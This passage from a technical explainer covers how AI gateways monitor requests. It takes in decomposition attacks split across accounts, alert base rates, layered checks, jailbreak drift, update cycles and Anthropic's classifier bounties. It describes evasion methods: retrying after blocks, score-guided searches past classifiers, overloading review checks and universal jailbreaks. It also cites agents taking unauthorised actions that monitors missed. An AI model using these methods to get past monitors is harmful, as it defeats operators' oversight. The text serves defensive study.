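The attacker can defeat that rule by asking again from the same account. The second request looks like the regular user's second request, so the defender allows it. Blocking second requests too would stop this attacker, but it would also block honest users who retry after a mistaken refusal. With wrongful blocks limited to 1%, the attacker's calculated success rate in the favourable case rises from zero with one attempt to 37% with two and 92% with 16.

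The gateway's allow-or-block replies also help the attacker more than the defender, because the attacker learns which combinations of wording and account pass, while the defender doesn't learn whether a blocked request came from an attacker. In a simulation, a program that learned only from these replies reached a success rate of 99.4%, compared with 47.2% for one that never changed its approach.

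#### The test on 91 tasks

The researchers also tested actual defences. They started with 500 synthetic programming tasks in cybersecurity and kept a task only if two commercial models refused it as a whole, the attacker's own model couldn't complete it alone, and that model could produce a working result by combining separately answered pieces. Each piece also needed at least ten benign requests that asked for the same function. This left 91 tasks with 365 pieces and 11,393 benign requests. Automated tests confirmed that answers to the benign requests provided the same functions as the pieces. Another 1.5 million ordinary requests represented unrelated traffic.

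The test varied which of the matching requests belonged to the attacker, so a defence couldn't succeed by recognising a particular wording. A defence counted as usable only if it blocked at most 1% of the matched benign requests and 0.5% of the unrelated ones. The following results are for attackers who made one attempt at each piece.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Matched benign requests blocked |
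|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| TwinGate | 100% | 0% |
| Clustering, adapted from Brown and colleagues | 100% | 0% |
| Judging each request with a running summary | 97.6% | 0.64% |
| Classifying the wording of single requests | 94.6% | 1.32%, over the cap |
| Matching requests to known pieces and tracking them | 93.9% | 1.42%, over the cap |
| Exact knowledge of every piece, all users pooled | 0% | 22.3%, over the cap |

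TwinGate and the clustering monitor blocked neither attacks nor matched benign requests at the thresholds that met the caps. Other TwinGate settings wrongly blocked at most 1% of matched benign requests but blocked 43% to 63% of unrelated traffic. The defence in the last row recognised every piece perfectly but still blocked more than a fifth of matched benign requests, because it couldn't tell which answers the attacker would combine.

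Every defence that met both caps let at least 99% of attacks succeed on the first attempt, and all of them by the second, on task families it hadn't seen. The researchers used an easier version of the test to confirm that it could register a successful defence. In that version, the wording classifier held the success rate to 8.75% and the defence that tracked known pieces held it to zero, but a single retry raised both rates to almost 99%.

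#### How far the result reaches

The theoretical argument about the ideal defender is stronger evidence than the scores of the individual defences, because it is unaffected by two problems with the tests. First, all the matched benign requests began with the same 162 characters, and four of the language-model judges read only the first 400 characters of a request. In most cases the question began after that point, which may have made those defences look worse than they are. Second, TwinGate had been trained on other collections of harmful tasks.

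The theory is limited by its assumption that honest users ask for the same pieces, since the harm from blocking a piece depends on how many of them do. The more encouraging results for clustering came from tests with ordinary coding traffic, where fewer harmless conversations may have resembled the attack. Traffic on a real service could be closer to the theory's assumption or to these tests. Sun and colleagues also had to invent the groupings of honest users, because public data don't show which accounts belong together.

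A company gateway that serves only employees should be closer to the favourable case, since it can link each person's requests. This is harder for public services, as the fraudulent accounts used for distillation showed. Stolen accounts can cause the same problem inside a company.

### The privacy cost of a longer memory

Stateful monitoring requires the operator to keep a history of requests, and keeping it longer gives better protection. In the image-classifier study, an attacker could avoid having accounts closed by waiting for old queries to expire before continuing. The total wait would be proportional to the retention period. If the service kept queries for 100 hours, an attack that would otherwise trigger 97 alarms would take 9,700 hours, or more than a year.

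Keeping users' requests for longer exposes more of them to leaks, curious staff and legal demands. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* proposes a monitor that searches past sessions for requests with a shared purpose, but warns that using it would raise problems of consent, retention, access control and auditing. The paper therefore presents the method as a way to select cases for review rather than a finished defence.

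Operators can store less data. Chen, Carlini and Wagner kept a list of 256 numbers for each picture instead of the picture. This saves space and reveals less about what the user sent, although a list that is useful for detecting misuse still reveals something. TwinGate merges similar old requests into one entry and discards entries that haven't matched anything for a long time. Its performance held up when the store had room for only a quarter of all requests, even when the attacker spaced the pieces as far apart as possible, but fell noticeably at 15%.

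Comparing accounts lets one user's requests affect how the gateway treats another. If a review draws on several customers' conversations, the operator may be unable to explain a block without disclosing what someone else asked. The operator of a gateway shared by several companies would also need their agreement before comparing their traffic.

### Linking accounts or limiting what answers can do

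Sun and colleagues conclude that better analysis of the same requests can't solve the problem. The defender needs new information or some control over the attacker, such as a reliable way to link identities, a cost for new identities, or control over how answers are used.

If the service could reliably link accounts that belong to one person, it could combine their histories. In the test, an imaginary defender that knew who would receive each answer stopped every attack without blocking any honest requests. Payment records, reputation and verified identity provide part of that information, but using them reduces access and privacy in the same way as the vendors' checks on security testers. Sun and colleagues also suggest privacy-preserving credentials, which are meant to let users prove a fact about themselves without revealing everything else.

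Making new identities harder to obtain limits how often an attacker can start again with a clean history. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues note that switching accounts already takes effort, may require new payment details, and can itself look unusual. How much this deters an attacker depends on how much the answers are worth to them. Chen, Carlini and Wagner estimated that their detector could raise the cost of one altered picture from about $20 to about $1,500 for an attacker who avoided alarms by sending filler queries. That might deter a prankster, but a criminal who expects to steal far more could pay it.

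Controlling how answers are used works even if the accounts remain anonymous. For example, a service can run model-written code in a closed environment and restrict which tools and systems the code can reach, which makes it harder for an attacker to assemble the pieces there. This works only while the output stays inside the service, because an attacker can copy text answers and combine them on their own computer.

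## False alarms and what to do with an alert

When attacks are rare, almost all of a detector's alerts can be false even if it catches nearly every attack and rarely flags a legitimate request. Legitimate requests are so numerous that the small percentage flagged by mistake can far outnumber the attacks.

### How many alerts are real

Let $\pi$ be the share of requests that are attacks, known as the base rate. Let $T$ be the detector's true positive rate and $F$ its false positive rate. By Bayes' rule, the share of alerts that are real is

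$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{alert})=\frac{\pi T}{\pi T+(1-\pi)F}.$$

Suppose a gateway receives one million requests a day, 100 of them attacks, and its detector has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. The detector flags 95 attacks and 9,999 legitimate requests, so only 0.94% of the 10,094 alerts are real. At two minutes per alert, reviewing all of them would take 336 hours, or a working day for 42 people.

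Catching all 100 attacks would raise the share of real alerts to only 0.99%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would help far more. The gateway would then produce about 195 alerts a day, 49% of them real, and one person could review them in six and a half hours.

The result also depends heavily on the base rate. The next table shows the share of alerts that are real if the detector still catches 95% of attacks.

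| Attacks per million requests | False positive rate 1% | False positive rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 9% |
| 100 | 0.9% | 49% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 90% |

Operators rarely know their base rate, so *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting the share of real alerts over a plausible range.

Axelsson's 2000 paper *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* applied this reasoning to computer networks. He imagined a small site with a million log records and two intrusions a day, with each intrusion affecting ten records. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, its false positive rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. The anomaly detectors whose published results he compared had rates at least ten times too high, while a few detectors based on known attacks came close.

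Axelsson expected a security officer who saw mostly false alarms to start ignoring all alarms. He cited advice from 1948 that a burglar should tackle an alarm system during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

Recent guard systems have the same problem. *StepShield* (2026) tested monitors for AI agents that exceed their instructions. A pattern-based monitor caught 86% of the bad cases but wrongly flagged 78% of the harmless ones. A language model acting as judge caught 95.4% and wrongly flagged 5.6%. Because 8.1% of the test cases were bad, 60% of the judge's alerts were real. *StepShield* treats that 8.1% rate as realistic, but with 100 attacks per million requests, only 0.17% of the judge's alerts would be real. Even the 0.05% refusal rate Anthropic measured for its production classifiers would mean about 500 false alarms a day in the example, or five for every attack.

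### Why good test results didn't carry over to practice

In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked why companies rarely used the anomaly detectors that did well in research papers. They pointed to differences between detecting intrusions and the tasks at which machine learning had succeeded.

Network traffic varies so much, even within one network, that it is hard to define what is normal. Errors also do more harm than in a task such as recommending books, because a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed intrusion can do serious damage. A detector flags unusual activity, but the operator needs to know whether to act on it, a problem Sommer and Paxson called the semantic gap. The answer can depend on local policy, since file-sharing traffic might break the rules at one organisation and be routine at another.

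The problem of variable traffic applies to language. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, set a probe on a small open model to block 1% of a collection of general instructions. They tried 100 harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones. The model refused 8 of them without the probe and 26 with it, so the probe's false positive rate on these prompts was at least 18%.

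False positive rates can also vary widely between applications. Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026), in *Escalate or Close*, tested fast classifiers on web requests and allowed each to send 5% of harmless traffic for closer examination. One classifier sent no requests from 11 of the 21 websites with enough data, but sent 88% of the requests from another, whose software routinely included a stray pair of brackets in them.

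The semantic gap also affects rule-based alerts. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites measurements from a security operations centre that received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day. Successful attacks made up 0.01% of these, or roughly 2 to 13 a day. Another 27% were failed attempts, and 49% were correct matches on activity with a legitimate business reason. Better pattern matching wouldn't have removed that 49%, because the rules had matched what they were meant to match.

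A language model can narrow the gap by interpreting a request in context, which the detectors of 2010 couldn't do, but it can still misjudge whether to intervene. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which a classifier, instead of the user, approves a coding agent's riskier actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user.

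The consequences of errors have changed the most. In 2010 an alert usually meant work for an analyst, but a gateway can now have another model examine it within seconds. However, a missed attack can do more harm than before if the model behind the gateway can make payments or delete files.

### Checking an alert twice

If a gateway acts only when two checks both flag a request, it can greatly reduce false alarms. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, describe the effect in terms of likelihood ratios. A check's likelihood ratio is its true positive rate divided by its false positive rate. If the two checks make independent errors, the odds that a request flagged by both is an attack are

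$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{T_1}{F_1}\cdot\frac{T_2}{F_2}.$$

Suppose each check catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate requests. In the example with a million requests, both checks flag about 90 attacks and 100 legitimate requests, so 47% of the remaining alerts are real. Requiring both checks to flag a request lowers the false positive rate from 1% to 0.01%, but misses about five more attacks than one check alone.

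This fails if the same harmless requests confuse both checks. For two checks whose errors on legitimate requests have correlation $\rho$, the share of legitimate requests that both flag is

$$F_1F_2+\rho\sqrt{F_1(1-F_1)F_2(1-F_2)}.$$

If the two checks' false alarms have a correlation of 0.3, the share of legitimate requests that both checks flag rises from 0.01% to 0.31%. The gateway then produces about 3,070 false alerts a day, and only 3% of its alerts are real. The second check wrongly flags only 1% of all legitimate requests, but it flags 31% of those the first check has wrongly flagged. An operator should therefore test the second check on the first one's false alarms, which may include many legitimate security questions, as well as on ordinary traffic.

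A second check can clear most false alarms even when it uses the same model as the first, as in Anthropic's auto mode. The first check, a quick yes-or-no decision that Anthropic tuned to be cautious, wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents. The model then reasoned about each flagged action before deciding, which cut the rate to 0.4%.

It also cleared some dangerous actions. The share of overeager actions it missed rose from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% figure comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports much worse results from a stress test with deliberately ambiguous instructions, in which auto mode missed 81% of unauthorised actions and wrongly blocked 19.8% of the others. Some of those actions never reached the classifier, but the miss rate was still 70% for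 the category of actions it is meant to check.

#### Blocking when either check objects

An operator more worried about missed attacks can block a request if either check flags it. This catches more attacks but combines the false alarms of both checks. In one test in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026), a second check on requests that the first had passed raised the true positive rate from 88% to 92% and the false positive rate from 2.6% to 4.3%.

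The benefit of using several checks together depends on whether they miss different attacks. Yang (2026) measured this in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* on 560 agent actions that should have been blocked.

| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Pattern rules and a language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

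The pattern rules were less accurate than a second language model but added more protection, because they missed different actions. Using models from different companies may not be enough to avoid shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models shared more errors when they came from the same developer, but also when they were individually more accurate.

Yang's test did not include an attacker who adapted to the checks. His pattern rules missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in a set from unfamiliar fields. Someone who knows the rules could also word an action to avoid them, so only the language model could catch it.

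Adding more safeguards can make a system nearly unusable. Alotaibi and Ahmed combined seven safeguards around the same small model. One of them, a guard model, alone reduced the success rate of an adaptive attack from 74% to 3% and refused 26 of the 100 harmless prompts. All seven together reduced that rate to 2% but refused 83 harmless prompts. The combination refused 23 prompts that the model had answered with each safeguard on its own, because some safeguards change the prompt or the way the model responds.

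### Choosing a response

Blocking is only one possible response to an alert. A gateway can respond more mildly when an alert is probably false and more strongly when the evidence is better or the request could do more harm.

| Response | Effect on a wrongly flagged user | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Log the request | none at the time, but someone may later read it | complete the attack |
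| Slow the account down | a wait | complete the attack more slowly |
| Send the request to a stronger check | a short delay | get past the stronger check |
| Withhold tools | the model answers but can't act | use the text of the answer |
| Ask for verification | effort and loss of privacy | use a stolen or verified account |
| Ask a person to review it | minutes or hours of delay | persuade or outlast the reviewer |
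| Block the request | no answer | revise the request and try again |

Let $p$ be the probability that an alert is real, $H$ the harm that a response would prevent, and $C$ its cost to a wrongly flagged user. Ignoring the operator's own costs, the response is worthwhile if

$$pH>(1-p)C.$$

Suppose a successful attack costs $1,000 and the response always prevents it. With the detector that wrongly flags 1% of legitimate requests, a response is worthwhile if it costs each wrongly flagged user less than $9.50. Asking the user to log in again might cost less than that, while suspending an account for a day probably wouldn't. With a false positive rate of 0.01%, the limit rises to about $950. A cheap automatic response can therefore be worthwhile even when most alerts are false and there are too many for a team to review.

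An operator can also wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as an alternative to acting on every signal immediately. Waiting helps when an attacker needs many attempts to get past the filter, since more flags are likely to follow, but not when the first flagged request would make an irreversible payment.

#### The cost of a stronger check

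A stronger check is slower and more expensive. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) describes one set of checks on agents' actions that caught 96% of attacks and wrongly flagged 16% of harmless actions. The checks added a median delay of 980 milliseconds, 966 of which came from a language model judging the agent's intent.

Kisielewicz and colleagues estimate that running Jev, a commercial classifier, on ten million web requests a day would cost about $93,000 a year. The follow-up check can cost more. At one cent per request, it would cost about $1.8 million a year if it received 5% of the traffic, or $36,500 if it received 0.1%.

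Sending more requests to a slower, stronger check doesn't always improve the results. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) tripled the range of uncertain scores that triggered the slower check, but a combined measure of accuracy barely changed on four of five test sets.

An attacker can also overload the stronger check with harmless requests that look suspicious. In Kisielewicz and colleagues' example, the stronger check can handle ten requests a second. It would take about 200 ordinary requests a second to reach that limit, but only about 10 if the attacker altered them to confuse Clef, another commercial classifier. The operator then has to delay legitimate users or let some requests through unchecked. Separate limits for each account would help, unless the attacker has many accounts.

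#### The limits of human review

People may review alerts poorly when nearly all of them are harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one such request with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while the automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

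Anthropic had a commercial reason to show that its classifier does better than its users. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and they were approving steps in a coding task, which differs from a security analyst's work. But the decline over a session fits Axelsson's concern that people stop paying attention to alarms that are usually false. Human review is therefore more useful for a small number of alerts that automatic checks couldn't settle, especially if the reviewer can see the account's history and contact the user.

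Studies also need to say how they count requests that a system sends to a person for review. Five of Yang's conclusions reversed depending on whether he counted such a referral as a caught attack or a missed one.

### What a refusal reveals

Explaining a block helps honest users correct wrongly blocked requests, but it also helps attackers revise malicious ones. Anthropic's auto mode tells the agent why an action was blocked and lets it look for a safer way to continue. This matters in long sessions because, with a false positive rate of 0.4%, an agent that takes 200 checked actions has about a 55% chance of being wrongly blocked at least once. Auto mode returns control to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, which limits how much a hijacked agent can learn from the explanations.

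Revealing exact scores is riskier. Kisielewicz and colleagues used Jev's scores to guide a search and got 43% of 99 attacks past it within 300 queries each. But Jev's answers to the same request vary, and it flagged the successful requests 60% of the time when the researchers resent them. A similar search got 26% of 72 attacks past Clef within 150 queries. Clef gives the same answer each time, so those requests kept working.

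A gateway can give all blocked users the same brief message and a reference number, and log the reason for support staff to look up. Response times may still show an attacker which requests looked suspicious, even when the gateway allows them. For example, most answers might start within one second, while requests sent to a stronger check take two.

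## Why fixed policies decay and how they are updated

A static policy can become less accurate after its release. One reason is drift, a change over time in attacks or in legitimate traffic. Another is that the model behind the gateway can gain abilities that the policy's author never considered.

### Three causes of decay

Attacks drift when successful evasions spread. Suppose attackers use 100 techniques equally often and a filter misses one of them, so it misses 1% of attacks. If attackers learn which technique works and switch half of all attempts to it, the filter misses just over 50%, even though no one has invented a new technique.

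Changes in legitimate use can raise the false positive rate. The detector in the earlier example flagged 30% of legitimate Persian requests and about 0.4% of other legitimate requests. Persian made up 2% of legitimate traffic, so the overall rate was 1%. If the company hires more Persian speakers and that share grows to 10%, the overall rate rises to 3.4%.

A fixed policy can become unsafe when the AI system it covers gains new abilities. Suppose a helpdesk assistant can only explain how to reset a password, so its policy allows every request about resets. If the company later gives the assistant a tool that carries out resets, the same policy could let an attacker take over the finance director's account by requesting a reset. A policy can also fail when a model becomes able to read images or another language, because the model can then follow instructions in a form that the filter doesn't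 check.

Let $x$ be a request and $y$ its correct label, allowed or forbidden. Spreading evasions and changing legitimate use alter $p(x)$, the mix of requests that arrive. The new reset tool alters $p(y\mid x)$, the correct label for the same text. Training a filter on recent traffic can correct for the first kind of change, but not for the second until someone revises the policy, because the old labels are now wrong.

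In a June 2026 announcement, NIST describes a proof that no fixed set of guardrails is robust against every adaptive prompt. The proof extends the logic of Kurt Gödel, who showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. According to CADE's *NIST study questions limits of fixed AI safety guardrails*, NIST recommends continual testing, regular updates and measures that limit the damage from a successful attack, and doesn't conclude that AI systems are impossible to secure. Operators need dated traffic to measure how soon a particular filter will decay, because a proof of this kind can't establish that.

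### Ten months of dated jailbreaks

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) assembles 19,650 harmless prompts and about 3,900 jailbreaks from February to December 2023. The harmless prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Each jailbreak is general-purpose, meaning it works with many different harmful requests.

Most of the jailbreaks came from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted and voted on jailbreaks. Archived copies show when each jailbreak became popular but not how often people used it, so the team had to simulate usage. It drew ten jailbreaks for each day, favouring those with the most votes half the time and those gaining votes fastest the other half. This produced 3,000 prompts from only 76 distinct jailbreaks. The rise and fall of each technique is therefore based on real votes, but the volumes are estimates.

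The team trained a detector, based on a three-billion-parameter language model, on the first month of data. Left unchanged, it missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. A second detector started the same way, but each week it labelled the new prompts and the team retrained it on all the data so far, treating its labels as correct. The team retrained a third detector weekly on correct labels to show the best that retraining could achieve. The table gives their true positive rates at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

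| Detector | Whole period | Last month |
|---|---|---|
| Trained once | 95.8% | 94.5% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Retrained weekly on correct labels | 99.7% | – |

Retraining the detector cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4.2% to 0.3%, without human labeling after the first month. This worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly. New ones were similar enough to old ones for the current detector to label them correctly, and training the next version on them prepared it for later jailbreaks.

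The decay was mild, since the unchanged detector still caught about 19 in 20 jailbreaks at the end. But Piet and colleagues assume that attackers don't know about the detector or adapt to it, so their results measure how the popularity of different jailbreaks changed in 2023. An attacker who searches for a request that passes can defeat a filter much sooner. Nasr and colleagues did so within a few dozen queries in most of their tests.

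### When a detector repeats its own mistakes

Self-training can reinforce a detector's mistakes. If the detector misses a jailbreak, it labels the jailbreak harmless, and the next version, trained on that label, learns to let similar ones through.

This seems to have happened when the detector started with one week of human labels instead of a month. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 97.5% of jailbreaks with weekly self-training, 98.0% without retraining, and 99.8% with retraining on correct labels. The team ran this experiment only once, so the half-point loss could be chance, but self-training clearly gave none of the benefit that correct labels did. Retraining every two months instead of every week lowered the figure to 96.3%. Self-training also failed to help a detector that needed less compute, in which the team trained only the final layer. Its detection rate fell from 96.4% to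 95.6% after training on its own labels but rose to 99.9% after training on correct ones.

Human reviewers could check the traffic that the detector passed for missed attacks, but they would find very few when attacks are rare. In the earlier example of a million requests a day, the detector missed five of 100 attacks. A reviewer reading unflagged requests at random would have to read about 200,000 to find each missed attack.

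Piet and colleagues built a separate monitor that detects jailbreaks by their effect rather than their wording. It examines a prompt only if the model's answer was harmful. A language model then separates the harmful request from the surrounding text, and the monitor combines the surrounding text with ten other harmful requests, each from a different category. If a test model gives harmful answers in at least five categories, the monitor reports a general-purpose jailbreak.

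At a false positive rate of 1%, the monitor caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that produced a harmful answer and 81.5% of all jailbreak attempts. The retrained detector did better on the same data, but the monitor did much better on two types of automated attack that weren't in the training data. The table counts only attacks that produced a harmful answer.

| Attack absent from the training data | Retrained detector | Separate monitor |
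|---|---|---|
| Gibberish added to the request | 14% | 79% |
| Text evolved by a search program (AutoDAN) | 10% | 51% |

The monitor still missed about half of the AutoDAN attacks, often because it couldn't separate the attack from the request when part of the text was nonsense. On the main data, it missed weak jailbreaks, jailbreaks written for a single request, and some that were too long for the test model. It also flagged some harmless prompts containing words such as "wound" or "abuse". Because of these errors, the team suggests using it to point analysts to possible new attacks, not to label training data automatically.

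Some new techniques are easier to catch. Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, removed one type of jailbreak at a time from a detector's training data and tested the detector on the type they had removed. It caught all the jailbreaks of two types and 96% of two others. It missed 8% of ethical appeals, the type least like the rest, compared with an average of 1.7% when it had trained on every type. All these jailbreaks came from the same published collections, so the removed types may have shared wording with those left in the training data. A detector's record on new variants of familiar attacks is therefore weak evidence of how it will do on an unfamiliar one.

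### The update cycle

When someone finds a bypass, the operator has to close it without reopening old ones or blocking legitimate work more often. For example, a company's monitoring might raise an alert about an account that had a dozen requests blocked and then got a similar one through.

A reviewer first confirms the bypass by reading the model's answer. If the model refused, the filter still has a gap, but the matter is less urgent. The reviewer then searches the logs for similar requests and groups the variants. If the search finds, for example, 40 variants from six accounts, the bypass has already spread. It will probably also find some legitimate requests with similar wording, which are worth keeping as harmless examples for training and testing.

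The operator can now write a pattern rule within an hour or retrain the guard model over several days. Either change needs testing on variants kept out of the training data, on old attacks and on legitimate traffic. The results in this table are invented.

| Test | Current filter | Pattern rule added | Guard model retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| New variants caught, of 50 | 2 | 31 | 47 |
| Old attacks caught, of 1,000 | 940 | 940 | 915 |
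| Ordinary requests wrongly flagged, of 10,000 | 50 | 52 | 49 |
| Security team's requests wrongly flagged, of 200 | 8 | 20 | 9 |

The retrained model looks best on the new bypass and on ordinary traffic, but it misses 25 old attacks that the current filter catches. Its developers should add more old attacks to the training data and retrain it. The pattern rule can't cause that problem because it only adds blocks, but it does flag 12 more of the security team's requests. The operator might apply the rule to everyone except the security team for a few days while the developers finish the retrained model.

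The next step is a trial in log-only mode, in which the new version records what it would have blocked while the old version keeps making the decisions. Cunningham and colleagues ran a month-long trial of this kind on Claude's traffic. Log-only trials are the safest way to discover false alarms that didn't appear in testing. They can't show how attackers will respond to the new version, because attackers see only the old version's decisions, and the new version adds no protection during the trial.

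An operator can then release the new version to a small share of traffic. Choosing that share by account is safer than choosing it by request. If the gateway sent a random 5% of requests to the new version, an attacker whose request the new version blocked could send it again and would probably reach the old version.

If the new version blocks too much legitimate work, the operator needs to restore the old one quickly. A rollback also reopens the bypass, so it helps if the operator can switch the temporary pattern rule and the guard model on or off separately.

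Few organisations have settled procedures for the monitoring that starts this cycle. NIST (2026) reviewed current practice through three workshops and a literature survey, and found repeated calls for more guidance on methods such as incident monitoring.

### How long a bypass stays open

A simple model shows how much speed matters. Suppose new bypasses appear at an average rate of $\lambda$ per day, at random and independently of each other, and each stays open for $W$ days. The average number open at any moment is $\lambda W$, and the chance that at least one is open is

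$$1-e^{-\lambda W}.$$

If a bypass appears every 10 days on average and stays open for 5 days, an average of 0.5 are open, and at least one is open about 39% of the time. Closing each bypass within a day cuts that to about 10%.

| A new bypass appears | Each open for 5 days | Each open for 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| every 30 days | 15% | 3% |
| every 10 days | 39% | 10% |
| every day | 99% | 63% |

If attackers automate their search, as in the last row, even an operator who closes every bypass within a day could have at least one open most of the time.

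A bypass is open from the moment an attacker finds it, which may be long before the operator notices. If four of the five days pass before anyone notices, repairing it in half a day instead of a whole one lowers the share of time that at least one bypass is open only from 39% to 36%. Noticing it after one day instead of four lowers that share to 18%. If every repair first spent a week in log-only mode, bypasses would stay open for 12 days and at least one would be open 70% of the time. A temporary rule can avoid most of that delay.

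Real bypasses probably don't arrive independently, because someone who finds one often finds several related ones. If they came in pairs every 20 days and each stayed open for 5 days, the average number open would still be 0.5, but at least one would be open only 22% of the time. Grouping variants helps because a single repair may close the whole group.

### Learning from one example

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether a defender could block a whole class of attack after seeing it once. They took one successful example of each of six jailbreak techniques and had a language model write 1,000 similar attempts for each. They used these to update defences around three models, including GPT-4o, then tested the defences on further attacks of the same kinds and on unseen variants.

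Retraining the guard model worked best, reducing the attack success rate by 99.6% for attacks of the same kind and by 93.6% for unseen variants. Pattern rules written by a language model also worked well on attacks of the same kind, cutting their success rate to less than a fifteenth of its original level, but they lost much more of their effect on the variants. This is a form of overfitting, in which a defence learns the details of earlier attacks instead of the features that make them attacks.

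The retrained guard still let through an average of 12% of attacks across both tests when it had only the original examples to learn from, compared with about 1.3% when it had 1,000 generated attempts per technique.

All five methods in the study increased refusals of harmless prompts, though retraining the guard did so only slightly. The study may understate this increase because its harmless prompts for training and testing both came from WildChat. Peng and colleagues also prepared the unseen variants in advance, so the study doesn't show what happens when attackers respond to the updated guard. They acknowledge that attackers who know how the updates work might exploit them.

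How well rapid repair works also depends on the kind of harm. It suits attacks that take many requests or that people first try on something minor, because the operator has time to react. It offers little protection if one answer or one payment can do serious damage. The operator also has to notice the attack, and the study assumed that a later review could identify every harmful answer.

### Written rules as training data

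Repairing bypasses one at a time is not enough when a whole policy has to change, for instance because a model gains an ability or a company decides to forbid a new subject. Collecting and labelling thousands of new examples by hand would take a long time. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a method developed at Anthropic that generates the examples from written rules.

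The developers write a list of permitted and forbidden categories, which they call a constitution. In chemistry, for example, it permits explaining the properties of household chemicals and forbids acquiring restricted ones. A language model writes requests and answers for each category. Software then translates and rephrases them and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks. One classifier learns from the requests and another from the answers. To change the policy, the developers edit the list and generate new data.

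The permitted categories are included so that the classifiers learn where the boundary lies and don't refuse everything that mentions a chemical. The method also partly addresses overfitting. In earlier experiments, the team trained models on past successful attacks and found that what the models learned didn't reliably carry over, for instance from ordinary text to code.

#### The first version

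Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a prototype and offered rewards of up to $15,000. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. None of them found one, but the prototype refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude's website, so it was unusable as a product.

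A revised version reduced the additional refusals to 0.38% of traffic, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In an automated test, it cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The increase in refusals was more noticeable for chemistry questions, so an average over all users understates the effect on chemists.

The tests also exposed a software error outside the classifiers that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens of an answer after a classifier had flagged it. Updates can also introduce such errors, which is a reason to test the whole gateway and not only the filter. Sharma and colleagues recommend regression tests, which check whether a new version has become weaker against a particular kind of attack even if it is better overall. They also recommend including real traffic in the tests and revising the written rules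 whenever testing reveals a weakness.

In February 2025, Anthropic opened a model guarded by classifiers to the public for a week and deliberately left the classifiers unchanged. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 conversations with it. For five days nobody got the model to answer all eight questions, but on the last two days four people did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, an advantage that real attackers lack. On a live service, Anthropic could have investigated accounts that repeatedly triggered the classifiers and updated them during the week. The demonstration doesn't show whether these measures would have stopped the four people who succeeded.

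#### The 2026 successor

Anthropic says the successor, which uses a probe and a second classifier, adds about 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4, compared with the first version's 23.7%. It also says that wrongful refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the drop in refusals may overstate the new design's contribution. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design for their own tests, it refused only 0.073% of production traffic. The successor's rate is about a third lower than that.

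People have continued to find bypasses. Participants in the reward programme found no universal jailbreak for an intermediate version with two classifiers, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort. The boundary-point attack defeated both Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. According to UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, both companies then added specific countermeasures.

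Updates can still make attacks take much longer. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the time the UK AI Security Institute needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, although the institute eventually broke every system it tested. Seven hours may discourage a casual attacker and gives an operator more time to notice the failed attempts.

### The arms race as a game

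An update changes what attackers do next, so its success against last month's attacks can overstate how well it will work. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. The filter's owner loses something with each error, and the spammer loses something with each change to a message. The spammer looks for the change that gets the message through with the smallest loss, and the filter's designer tries to allow for that choice in advance.

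Let $A(x)$ be the disguise that an attacker would choose for an original request $x$. The probability that an attack arrives in the form $x'$ is then

$$P_A(x'\mid\text{attack})=\sum_{x:\,A(x)=x'}P(x\mid\text{attack}).$$

The sum covers every original request that the attacker would turn into $x'$. In this invented example, a company receives requests for help with break-ins. Some ask openly, and others claim to be part of a security contest.

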